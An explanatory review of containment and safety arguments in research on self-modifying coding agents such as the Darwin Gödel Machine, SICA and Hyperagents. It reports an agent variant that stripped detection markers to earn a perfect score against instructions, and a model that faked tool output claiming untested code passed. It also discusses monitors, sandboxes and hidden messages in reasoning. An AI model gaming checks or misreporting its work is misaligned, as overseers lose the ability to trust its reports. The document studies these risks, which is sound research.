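# Safety Claims and Containment in Research on Self-Modifying AI Agents

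## How agents that rewrite themselves work

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that edits its own code, prompts or tools and then runs the edited version. Researchers have written about machines that improve themselves since the 1960s, but the first working examples built on large language models date from 2023. Many of them are programming agents, because an agent is itself software, and one that can change other people's code can in principle change its own.

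The groups that build these agents tend to publish statements about safety along with their results, and other researchers have questioned how much those statements establish. Knowing in some detail how one such system works helps in judging both the statements and the criticism. A good example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* in May 2025.

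### The parts of the system

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program that prompts it, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scaffolding" for a program of this kind, which structures many calls to a model to get better outputs than a single call would. "Scaffold" now commonly has a wider meaning, covering all the code, prompts and tools around a model that make it an agent.

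The DGM's first agent had a thin scaffold, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files. A single prompt gave the location of a code repository, the problem to solve and how to run the repository's tests. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The model was frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers learned in training) stayed the same while the scaffold changed.

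Each self-modification produces a new version of the agent, called a variant. The DGM stores its variants in an archive, from which it chooses the next ones to modify. The archive also records each variant's lineage, the chain of changes leading back to the first agent. The evaluator consists of the tests and code used to score each variant. For the DGM, these come from two public benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agents operate entirely within a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach or damage.

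### One turn of the loop

A run starts with one agent in the archive and repeats the same six steps.

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few children so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. Its prompt also contains the parent's source code, the fix that the parent attempted, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results.
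3. From this o1 drafts one proposal for a better agent, written like the feature requests that software developers file on GitHub. The instructions ask for something useful in any repository, not a patch for the failed task.
4. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming job, except that the repository it has to edit is its own. The edited copy is the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. In the SWE-bench experiment, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets a further 140.
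6. If the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive. Otherwise the program throws it away.

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents kept the basic ability to edit code, so almost half failed at the last step. A child agent does not need to beat its parent to enter the archive. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two variants, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues take this as the main argument for an archive, since a search that built only on its current best agent would have dropped both.

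The score matters in step 1. For an agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the first is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight has dropped to 0.05 and its advantage is nearly gone. An agent's chance reaches zero only if it solves every task, because the rule then excludes it.

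The self-modification in steps 2 and 3 is only partly the agent's own work. The agent writes the edit, but a different model, o1, decides what the edit should address, working from a prompt that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues say they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, and that nothing fundamental stops an agent from diagnosing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, describes the diagnosis step as handcrafted, closed to modification and a bottleneck on the whole process. Answers could also leak at this step, because o1 sees the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues report that they inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no agent that had memorised test cases.

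### What the agent could and could not change

The agent could change anything in its own Python repository, including its prompts, its tools, and the order of its steps. Its changes look much like what a human engineer would have tried. It began viewing files by line range and editing them by replacing a string instead of the whole file. Later variants made several attempts at a task and used another model call to pick the best one, or considered earlier attempts when starting a new one.

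The agents could not change the model's weights, how the archive was maintained, or how parents were selected. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but they leave that to future work because of the computing it would require.

It is a little less clear whether the agent can modify its evaluator. The paper's pseudocode treats evaluation as a function outside the agent, and the main text confines self-improvement to the agent's own code. However, the ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as the agent's codebase "and evaluation harnesses" (the programs that run the tests). This is most likely loose wording, but the distinction still matters because an agent that could edit its own grader could raise its score much more easily.

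### What the DGM achieved

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset of tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The full Polyglot figure is the most trustworthy of these. The first agent scored about the same on the subset as on the whole benchmark, so the subset was not unusually easy. But the winning agent scored seven points higher on the subset, as one would expect when a search selects the winner using the same tasks on which it reports the score. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of at most 200 tasks, and is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation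 of 2.3 points.

They also ran the system with parts removed or replaced:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agent that makes the edits never improves, but scores still rise by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, more than half of the full gain in both cases. So a large part of the DGM's gain comes from searching over scaffolds with a fixed editor. One can credit the rest to agents getting better at modifying agents, though the full system also cost about twice as much to run.

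The improved scaffolds carried over to other models, though unevenly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, they scored 35.6% and 36.8%, a difference of about three tasks.

These results are all from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report a rise from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model. Their starting score was already well above the DGM's final score, so the difference between the two results reflects the models at least as much as the methods. Still, the newer result is a reason not to treat the DGM's scores as the limit of what the technique can do.

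### The other systems

The DGM belongs to a family whose members differ mainly in what they may rewrite.

STOP, from October 2023, is the earliest of the group. It starts with a short "improver" program that prompts GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code, then applies the improver to its own source. Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model does not change.

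*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can read and rewrite its own code in memory while it runs, including the code that does the rewriting.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) appeared in April 2025, a month before the DGM. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave it access to its whole Python codebase, including the "overseer", a model that monitors the agent for loops and departures from the task and can cancel its work. The best agent so far makes each new edit. Over 15 iterations, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

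Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine, both from 2026, extend the design. In Hyperagents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put the procedure that proposes changes into the same editable program as the agent, which removes the DGM's fixed diagnosis step. Parent selection and evaluation stay fixed in the main experiments. Agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine rewrite their own source code as in the DGM, but each edit can draw on failures from several tasks or on the record of an agent from another lineage.

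*Infinity Machine*, by the independent researcher Ganesan (2026), describes a system that explicitly separates what the agent can change from what it cannot. The agent can edit a "genome" that holds the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the procedure for proposing changes. It cannot write to the "kernel", which holds the scorers, the archive and the gate that every change must pass. The system runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. It is better evidence about design than about self-improvement, because the kernel rejected, on grounds of cost, the only playbook that the system wrote for itself and tried to adopt.

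The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups Gödel Agent and the DGM with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which assesses how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

### From proof to testing

Several of these names refer to a much older proposal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Comparing the newer agents with this machine shows why their safety became something to test by experiment.

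Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it can show that making a particular rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine runs the rewrite only after finding such a proof, and the rewrite may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so the proof has to account for better rewrites the machine might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can call the accepted changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

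A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful according to its utility function. This does not prove that the change is safe, because a machine with a badly chosen utility function would correctly prove that harmful rewrites are useful. The proof would at least establish something about a change before the machine made it, but the machine would have to reject every improvement it could not prove, however good.

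Zhang and colleagues argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an agent built on a language model will help. For example, a new testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The DGM therefore tests modified agents instead of requiring proof. A child agent only has to be able to still edit code to enter the archive, and its benchmark score then affects how often it becomes a parent. The later systems use different criteria for accepting changes, but they also rely on measured results.

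A high score shows that a variant solved a certain share of a particular set of programming tasks. It is very little evidence of behavior the evaluator did not measure, such as whether the variant would still decline a harmful request or leave alone files it should not touch. Those questions need separate experiments, and until someone runs them, safety depends heavily on the conditions under which the agents operate. Zhang and colleagues report that they took precautions in all their experiments, including sandboxing and human oversight.

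## The authors' case that their experiments were contained

The DGM paper discusses risks and precautions in its safety section, which extends to an ethics statement and appendices. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page for general readers, covers the same ground more briefly. Both texts list precautions and give reasons for thinking that the experiments were safe to run.

### The argument for the DGM

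Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM operated "within safe research boundaries". Their reasons come down to six premises:

1. The agents did all their work, including rewriting themselves, inside isolated sandboxes.
2. Every execution in a sandbox had a strict time limit, along with limits on computing resources.
3. The agents had a narrow job, which was to edit their own Python code so as to score better on particular coding benchmarks.
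4. The researchers actively monitored the agents' performance and their code changes.
5. The archive kept a full record of changes and test results, so that people could trace a problem to its origin and go back to an earlier version.
6. The language models behind the agents stayed frozen, and they were too limited to be dangerous.

The case for containment rests mainly on isolation, because a sandbox limits the damage a bad program can do, whatever made it bad. According to the ethics statement, the agents could not modify the host machine and had limited network access. Sakana AI describes "strict limits on access to the web". The experiments reached their language models through the providers' online services, so they needed some outside connection, though the agents' own code may not have been able to use it. The researchers also kept the agents out of real development environments, so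 a flaw in an evolved agent could not affect users.

The time limits guard against an agent that exhausts the machine's resources or runs indefinitely, but they apply to each execution separately. A SWE-bench run lasted about two weeks, and code that one agent wrote could pass to its descendants throughout that time. So the time limits do little about a harmful change already in the archive, and the argument relies on monitoring and records to deal with it.

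The narrow task limits which skills the search rewards more than it limits the code an agent could write. Zhang and colleagues stress that Python can express any computation, so the DGM could potentially build any program. But a variant's chance of becoming a parent rose only with its coding score, so the selection rule did not favor other skills for their own sake.

The researchers report finding no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in their monitoring. A run produces only 80 new agents, so people could feasibly read every change, but the loop did not wait for them to do so. In an appendix on future work, Zhang and colleagues say that the system evaluates its modifications "without any human intervention". The human oversight they mention elsewhere most likely means that people watched the experiments and reviewed the changes, but did not have to approve each one before it took effect.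 The paper says the reviewed changes were "primarily" about improving coding, while Sakana AI writes "solely".

The best evidence for the value of the archive comes from a side experiment, in which the researchers asked the DGM to stop its agents from inventing the output of tools they had never used. One variant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for, against explicit instructions. Sakana AI says the traceable lineage let the team catch this quickly, and adds that more work is needed to prevent such cheating. Traceability did succeed here, but the case was easy because the variant was only two modifications away from the first agent and the researchers already knew that agents might try to game this score.

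These premises are more convincing together than separately. To do harm, a variant would have to emerge from a search that rewards only coding, run on a model with little ability to plan an escape, act before its time ran out, and get past the sandbox, all while leaving a record of its code in the archive. That is unlikely even if every safeguard is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues don't make this argument explicitly, but it is the most charitable explanation of their confidence. In an appendix they write that the work was "never unsafe", and add in the same sentence that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

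### Weak models and frozen weights

Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on safeguards such as sandboxing and on the current limitations of the best language models. These limitations matter because a sandbox is software and may have flaws. A weaker model is less likely to find them, so the researchers depend less on the sandbox being secure.

Freezing the weights is supposed to keep the agent contained, because the model inside it has the same abilities at the end of the run as at the start, however often the agent rewrites its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as "inherently limited" by its underlying model. They present this as a drawback for performance, but it also supports their case for safety.

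Robeyns and colleagues, who built SICA, expect higher risks from a system that also updated its model's weights. They cite one of their own results as evidence that scaffolding alone can bring only limited gains. SICA tried to improve itself on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using a sub-agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini for difficult reasoning. On its own, with reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The full agent averaged 76% across the two, and further rounds of self-modification brought little improvement. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's crude attempts to make the model reason step by step interrupted reasoning it already did well.

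This result shows only that a scaffold adds little where the model already performs well unaided, which is a narrower claim than the one the safety argument depends on. On SWE-bench tasks, the same system roughly tripled its score without changing the model's weights. So a frozen model puts some limit on an agent, but that limit can be far above the agent's initial performance.

The limit also moves whenever someone substitutes a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, raised the score of the DGM's best scaffold without a new search. An argument from weak models therefore applies only to particular models at a particular time. Zhang and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write of "current" limitations and of what they have found "at this stage". Anyone who runs such a system on newer models, as Ganesan did with the Infinity Machine in 2026, would have to show again that the models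 are weak.

### What the DGM's authors concede

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that containment solves every problem with self-modifying agents. Their main worry is that the self-modification loop optimizes a benchmark score, and could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out safety or robustness. Repeated self-modification could also produce code too complex for people to understand or control. They suggest building in a component that the agent cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. They also think that self-improvement might one day directly improve safety.

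The ethics statement also raises a concern about dual use, since better coding agents could help people write harmful code as well as maintain software. Zhang and colleagues judge that the benefits outweigh this risk, and discourage anyone from running the agents without a sandbox or in settings where security matters.

Several of these worries appeared earlier in research on open-ended systems, which are designed to keep producing new things without a fixed end point. Both the DGM and Hyperagents papers cite Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI* (2020). Jeff Clune is also an author of both later papers, so the demand for safety work comes partly from the people who build these agents. The 2020 paper focuses mainly on a tension between control and creativity. People value open-ended search because it finds things its designers did not think of, but this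 also makes its results hard to predict or control. Tighter restrictions may make the search safer but less inventive. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue that this tension makes the safety of open-ended search a research problem in its own right.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues make the point more forcefully in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), a position paper that both teams cite. They argue that open-ended AI brings significant and underexplored risks, including that such systems are hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control. They call on several groups, including developers, to act.

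Containment meets only part of this demand. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach during an experiment, but it does not make the results of an open-ended search easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues agree that more is needed, and call for much more safety research and a discussion across society of what should count as safe AI.

### Observability in SICA

In the safety section of the SICA paper, Robeyns and colleagues rely mainly on observability and do not appeal to isolation. By observability they mean that people can and do oversee every aspect of the system. They built a web interface that shows the events in a run as they happen, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and its calls to sub-agents.

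SICA's monitoring model, the overseer, runs every 30 seconds by default and after important events. It receives a record of which agents have called which others, and of their messages and tool use. It can cancel an agent or, as a milder step, send it a note. Its standard instructions are mostly to look for agents that are stuck, repeating work or wasting resources. Robeyns and colleagues say that developers could instruct it to cancel agents for other kinds of behavior, and could run it on a different model from the agent it watches. As they describe it, the overseer therefore supervises progress more than it guards against harm. SICA can also modify the overseer.

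Robeyns and colleagues' argument depends on the agent's written reasoning accurately reflecting what it is doing. A model could in principle hide messages in its reasoning that a human reader would miss. Robeyns and colleagues consider this difficult, though not impossible, for a model whose weights don't change, because the improvement process never trains it to do so. They therefore call observability a strong mitigation. For systems that also update their weights, they write that observability alone is "clearly inadequate" and that researchers need to find other safety mechanisms.

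As a further safeguard, they propose adding safety tests to the benchmarks and checking each new agent before it modifies its successor, but they did not do this in their experiments. SICA chose its best agent with a utility function that gave half the weight to benchmark performance and a quarter each to low cost and speed. It cancelled the run of any agent that took more than 300 seconds on a problem and halved the agent's utility for that problem. These limits contain an agent to some extent, but Robeyns and colleagues present them mainly as a way to make it efficient.

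### Limits on what an agent may change

Researchers can also contain a self-modifying agent by preventing it from changing some parts of the system. Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent can rewrite even the code that does the rewriting, and they call for constraints on the modifications such agents may make.

The DGM had constraints of this kind from the start. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection of parents fixed because of their limited computing budget, not primarily for safety. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues put the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection outside the agent's reach. They say they did so to ensure safety, prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and keep runs comparable.

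This boundary matters more in Hyperagents than in the DGM because much more lies inside it, including the agent's memory, error handling, logging and the procedure that proposes changes.

Hyperagents also describes the physical containment in more detail. Code that the agents wrote ran in Docker containers (a common way to isolate programs) with a restricted workspace, no general external network access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. The word "general" seems to leave room for exceptions. According to the tool description given to the agent, it has no internet access through the command-line tool but can install common software packages from a mirror. This description is only a message to the model, so it does not establish how the researchers configured the network.

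Zhang and colleagues also logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results. They kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it does see. They report that human oversight continued throughout the experiments, though they don't specify in the safety section who reviewed what, or when.

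The team has already run a supplementary experiment in which the agents could rewrite the rule for selecting parents, starting from random choice. With the rule fixed at random choice, the average test score on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference accepted and designing rewards for a simulated robot, rose from 0.030 to 0.428. It reached 0.491 with an editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' handcrafted rule. None of the differences between the three rules was statistically significant. In every run, the agents soon came up with variants of a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. This behavior is hardly alarming, but it shows that agents can take over part of the process that the team otherwise holds fixed for safety.

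In future work, Zhang and colleagues would like to let the system modify the rest of the outer search process, the evaluation protocols, the execution environment and "eventually its hardware". For now they accept a trade-off: they think keeping these components fixed makes experiments safer and more stable but prevents the system from being fully self-modifying.

They concede that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable. They doubt that safety should be framed solely in terms of absolute guarantees or full interpretability, and put more weight on how much people are willing to trust such systems and for what benefits. In an appendix, they add that the agents will optimize for whatever biases a benchmark contains, and that safety will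 increasingly depend on the quality of the evaluation. If they are right, better evaluation will improve the safety of later systems more than better sandboxing will.

### Edits that descendants inherit

Liu and colleagues begin their ethics section for the Mendel Gödel Machine by warning that a mistaken or adversarial edit "can persist in later descendants", a risk that ordinary models don't have. If an agent makes a bad change to its own tools, every agent descended from it may inherit the flaw unless a later edit removes it. An archive with a full lineage helps to undo the damage, because people can find the change and discard everything that came after it. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and the evaluation won't reveal a flaw that doesn't lower the score.

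Their own system might give a flaw a second way to spread, since its agents can learn from the records of other lineages. An agent could presumably pick up bad practices as well as good ones from these records, even though it doesn't copy another agent's source code. Liu and colleagues don't raise this possibility.

Liu and colleagues report that self-modification and evaluation ran in containers with no network access, and that the agents could read the host's files but not write to them. They ran the search with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on eight H100 processors, so the agents probably had no need to contact an outside model provider. They say these arrangements follow the safety protocol of earlier archive-based systems.

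They also write that the protection covers only the sandboxed coding setting, and that any use outside it requires a fresh review of the boundary around the agent. If someone gave such an agent access to production systems, external services or writable storage, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse. They acknowledge that they did not carry out a dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents, so security problems from the models or training data may remain.

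### The precautions compared

The table covers four systems from 2025 and 2026. "Not stated" means that the main text and safety section give no information about a precaution. The researchers may still have taken it without reporting it.

| | SICA (2025) | DGM (2025) | Hyperagents (2026) | Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Not stated | Isolated sandboxes; no ability to modify the host | Docker containers with a restricted workspace | Containers with read-only access to the host's files |
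| Network access | Not stated | Limited | No general external access | None |
| Time and resource limits | 300 seconds and 10 dollars per problem | Strict time and resource limits | Limits on time, memory and computing power | 200 evaluations and 24 self-modifications in total; limits on single executions not stated |
| Human role | People can follow events in a web interface | Monitoring of performance and code changes; no human step in the evaluation | Oversight throughout; details not stated | Not stated for the experiments; safety review advised before wider use |
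| Lineage kept | Archive of earlier agents and their results | Archive of all code changes and evaluations | Archive, plus logs of prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures | Tree of variants with their code and results |
| Do the weights change? | No | No | No | No |
| Limits the authors admit | Observability is inadequate once weights change | Scaled-up versions could be unsafe; benchmarks may miss safety | Safeguards may become strained or infeasible | Bad edits persist; no dedicated safety audit |

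The four systems differ in almost every row of the table except the one on weights. All the teams used models whose weights were frozen, so none of these papers reports on containing an agent that retrains its own model. Zhang and colleagues, in their DGM paper, and Robeyns and colleagues both name training the model along with the scaffold as future work.

### What changed from 2023 to 2026

STOP, the earliest of these papers, claimed less about containment than the later ones. In it, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) discussed concerns about self-improving technology and tested how often the code their system generated bypassed a sandbox. The later papers mostly describe their sandboxes without reporting a comparable measurement. Yin and colleagues called for constraints in 2024.

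By 2025, researchers were using the safety section to argue that their own experiments were safe. Robeyns and colleagues argued that people could see what SICA was doing, and Zhang and colleagues defended the DGM by citing isolation, monitoring and the use of weak models. The DGM paper also contains the strongest assurance in this group, that the work was "never unsafe".

The 2026 papers describe their precautions more concretely. Liu and colleagues specify containers with no network and read-only access to the host, while the DGM's ethics statement refers to "limited network access". The teams also became stricter about preventing test leaks. The model that diagnosed failures in the DGM could read a benchmark's hidden tests, whereas Liu and colleagues report that their agents had no access to private tests or their results during evolution.

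The conclusions, meanwhile, became more cautious. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues repeat that their system stays within safe research boundaries, but they now cite sandboxing and controlled evaluations. The safety section no longer mentions the limitations of current models. They don't explain the omission, which may just be a matter of wording. It could also be a response to better models, since those limitations become a weaker argument for safety as models improve. Liu and colleagues describe only the conditions under which they ran their agents and make no general claim that the agents are safe.

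These papers are too few to show much of a trend across the field, and their judgments are not independent. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both the DGM and Hyperagents, and Liu and colleagues adopted the precautions of earlier teams. The agreement about sandboxes and archives shows that such precautions have become customary in this line of research, but it is weaker evidence that they work than successful tests by several separate teams would be.

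## The authors' case that self-improvement can serve safety

Some researchers who use sandboxes and archives to limit the harm a self-modifying agent can do also argue that self-improvement could itself produce safer agents. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that people could in principle direct the process at safety and interpretability (how well people can understand what a system does and why). Sakana AI calls this a "novel pathway" to safer AI.

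### Putting safety into the score

In the DGM, variants that solve more coding tasks become parents more often. If the evaluator also counted honest reports or refusals of harmful requests, variants that did these things would have more descendants, and whatever made them honest or cautious would spread through the archive. By this argument, the loop can improve anything that researchers can score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent might discover better internal safeguards or make itself more transparent. In one of their examples, an agent adopts principles like those of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Robeyns and colleagues rely on the same idea when they propose adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks.

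The argument requires a score that measures the right property and still measures it when agents are optimized to raise it. A benchmark's hidden tests do this reasonably well for coding. Most of the disagreement is about whether researchers can build a comparable score for safety.

Coding is a special case for another reason, which Zhang and colleagues explain in Hyperagents. Self-modification is itself programming, so a DGM variant that scores better on programming tasks will probably also be better at improving itself. If the score measured poetry, they point out, a variant that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at editing its own code. Similarly, a DGM scored only on honesty might become more honest, but it should have no particular tendency to get better at finding further improvements. Hyperagents is meant to remove this limitation by making the improvement procedure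 editable too, but its experiments cover coding, paper review, robotics and the grading of mathematics, not safety.

### The experiment on faked tool results

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in their side experiment on invented tool output. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had a very long context full of earlier tool calls and their results, it sometimes wrote out a new call and result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one log, an agent working on Django, a Python framework for building websites, reported that six tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had not run any of them. It also explained what each test verified and why they had run so fast. As Sakana AI explains, such a log becomes part of the agent's context, so the agent later acts as if its changes had passed the tests.

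To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to its record whenever the agent actually used a tool. A model that made up a tool call would tend to copy the format it had seen, including the markers. The scoring code therefore searched the model's own text for the markers and counted any it found as evidence of a faked call.

Each variant worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It got one point if the log contained no faked tool use, and a second if the model had also used tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks. The second point is a rough measure, since an honest agent will sometimes have no reason to use a tool.

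Zhang and colleagues describe one run of 150 iterations, which used the same settings as the main experiments except for the score and the number of tasks. They single out two variants, nodes 96 and 114.

Node 96 had the second-highest score, an average of 1.67 over three tasks, or five of six possible points. If the scoring code gave only whole points, the agent must have scored 2, 2 and 1. The detector would then have found no faked tool use, because a task with a faked call would have scored 0 and kept the average at or below 1.33. The agent would have lost its one point for a call to Claude in which the model used no tool. The agents in node 96's lineage first improved their records of tool use so that they could recognise a faked call. They then tried various remedies, including deleting the faked text whenever the scaffold determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues say that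 node 96 solved the problem to some extent without cheating.

After only two modifications, the variant Node 114 earned a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against instructions. Its scaffold still recorded each tool call, but in a new format that omitted the markers. Without them, the detector registered the problem as gone, although the agent had not fixed it.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They connect it to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

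It isn't clear that the agent intended to cheat. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from it, and a comment in the new code mentions only a change to a structured format. The search can reward cheating without intent, because a variant that disables the detector by accident gets the same score as one that does so on purpose. But knowledge of the detector seems to matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. It may also have happened more than once, as Sakana AI writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", which the team noticed through the lineage.

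### How much the experiment establishes

The run shows that a self-modifying agent can find changes that help with a fault other than low coding scores. The result is modest, and Zhang and colleagues call the investigation preliminary.

Zhang and colleagues used only three tasks because an agent that fakes tool use on one task will probably do so on others. That is a fair reason to think three tasks can reveal the fault, but a weaker reason to think they can show it is gone, particularly since the search selected variants on those same tasks. Their account of the experiment includes no test on other tasks, no repeat of the run, and no comparison with what a programmer could have achieved by editing the scaffold by hand. They also don't say whether node 96 was still as good at coding.

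Deleting the faked text helps, because the agent can no longer mistake its own invention for a real test result. But the model still makes up the result, and the tests still don't run unless something else in the scaffold makes the agent run them. Deleting the text also removes what the detector searches for, so the first point in the score can't distinguish an agent that has stopped faking tool use from one that still fakes it and then deletes the text. Only the second point rewards using the real tool. I would not call this cheating, but it is closer to what node 114 did than a reader would guess from the two scores.

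### A part of the system that the agent cannot modify

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a self-modifying agent given safety principles at the start may not keep them. They therefore suggest an unmodifiable component that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, but they mention it only in a parenthesis and don't provide a design.

At node 114, the agent could defeat the checking functions without changing them, because they relied on markers that its own code produced. Making the evaluator unmodifiable is therefore not enough if the agent controls the evidence that the evaluator examines. The fixed part of such a design would have to collect its own evidence, for example by logging every command that runs and comparing the log with the model's output, so that removing the markers would have no effect.

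Some later systems come close to the proposal. Ganesan's Infinity Machine keeps its scorers and the gate for accepting changes out of the agent's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own scaffold, and warns that the agent could remove safety restrictions written into the scaffold or find a way to get the answers directly during evaluation. The researchers put all their safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify, including the interface through which it acts, a check that rejects edits to anything but the scaffold, and a scan of the evaluation records for some kinds of cheating. They advise anyone who deploys such a system to do the same and to review the evolved code before using it. Zhang and colleagues' proposal goes further, since its fixed part would judge the agent as a whole and stop it if necessary.

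An unmodifiable evaluator stops an agent from tampering with its score, but the agent can still find a bad way to earn a good one, as happened in a larger experiment on safety.

### Evolving scaffolds for safety

Zhang and colleagues support their claim by citing *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), which describes a search that scores scaffolds on safety as well as capability. A separate "Meta Agent", based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes all the scaffolds and never changes itself, so AgentBreeder is not strictly a self-modifying agent. This setup resembles the version of the DGM in which the first agent makes every edit.

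The search starts with seven scaffolds designed by people. Most organise several calls to a model, for example by having copies of the model debate a question. The program groups the scaffolds by similarity of design. Within each group it keeps those on the Pareto front, meaning no other scaffold in the group is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Meta Agent then creates new scaffolds by modifying one of these or combining two, making ten per generation for 20 generations.

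Rosser and Foerster measured safety with SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, some of them modified to get around a model's refusals. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into yes-or-no questions and had a model grade each answer against them. They ran the search three times, each with a different capability benchmark: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for science. They also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, to catch scaffolds that scored as safe only because their answers were unhelpful.

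The table gives the results on 250 test questions that the search had not used. The original scaffolds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 on safety and between 85.2 and 87.2 on helpfulness.

| Scaffold | Capability of the seven originals | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best from the DROP run | 61.4 to 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Best from the MMLU run | 77.6 to 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
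| Best from the GPQA run | 28.4 to 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| Highest safety score in the GPQA run | 28.4 to 32.4 | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, from 40.8 for the safest original scaffold to an average of 73.2 for the three best scaffolds. But the gain varied widely. Safety more than doubled in two of the three runs and rose by only about a fifth in the other, where the 95% confidence intervals for the new scaffold and the safest original overlap.

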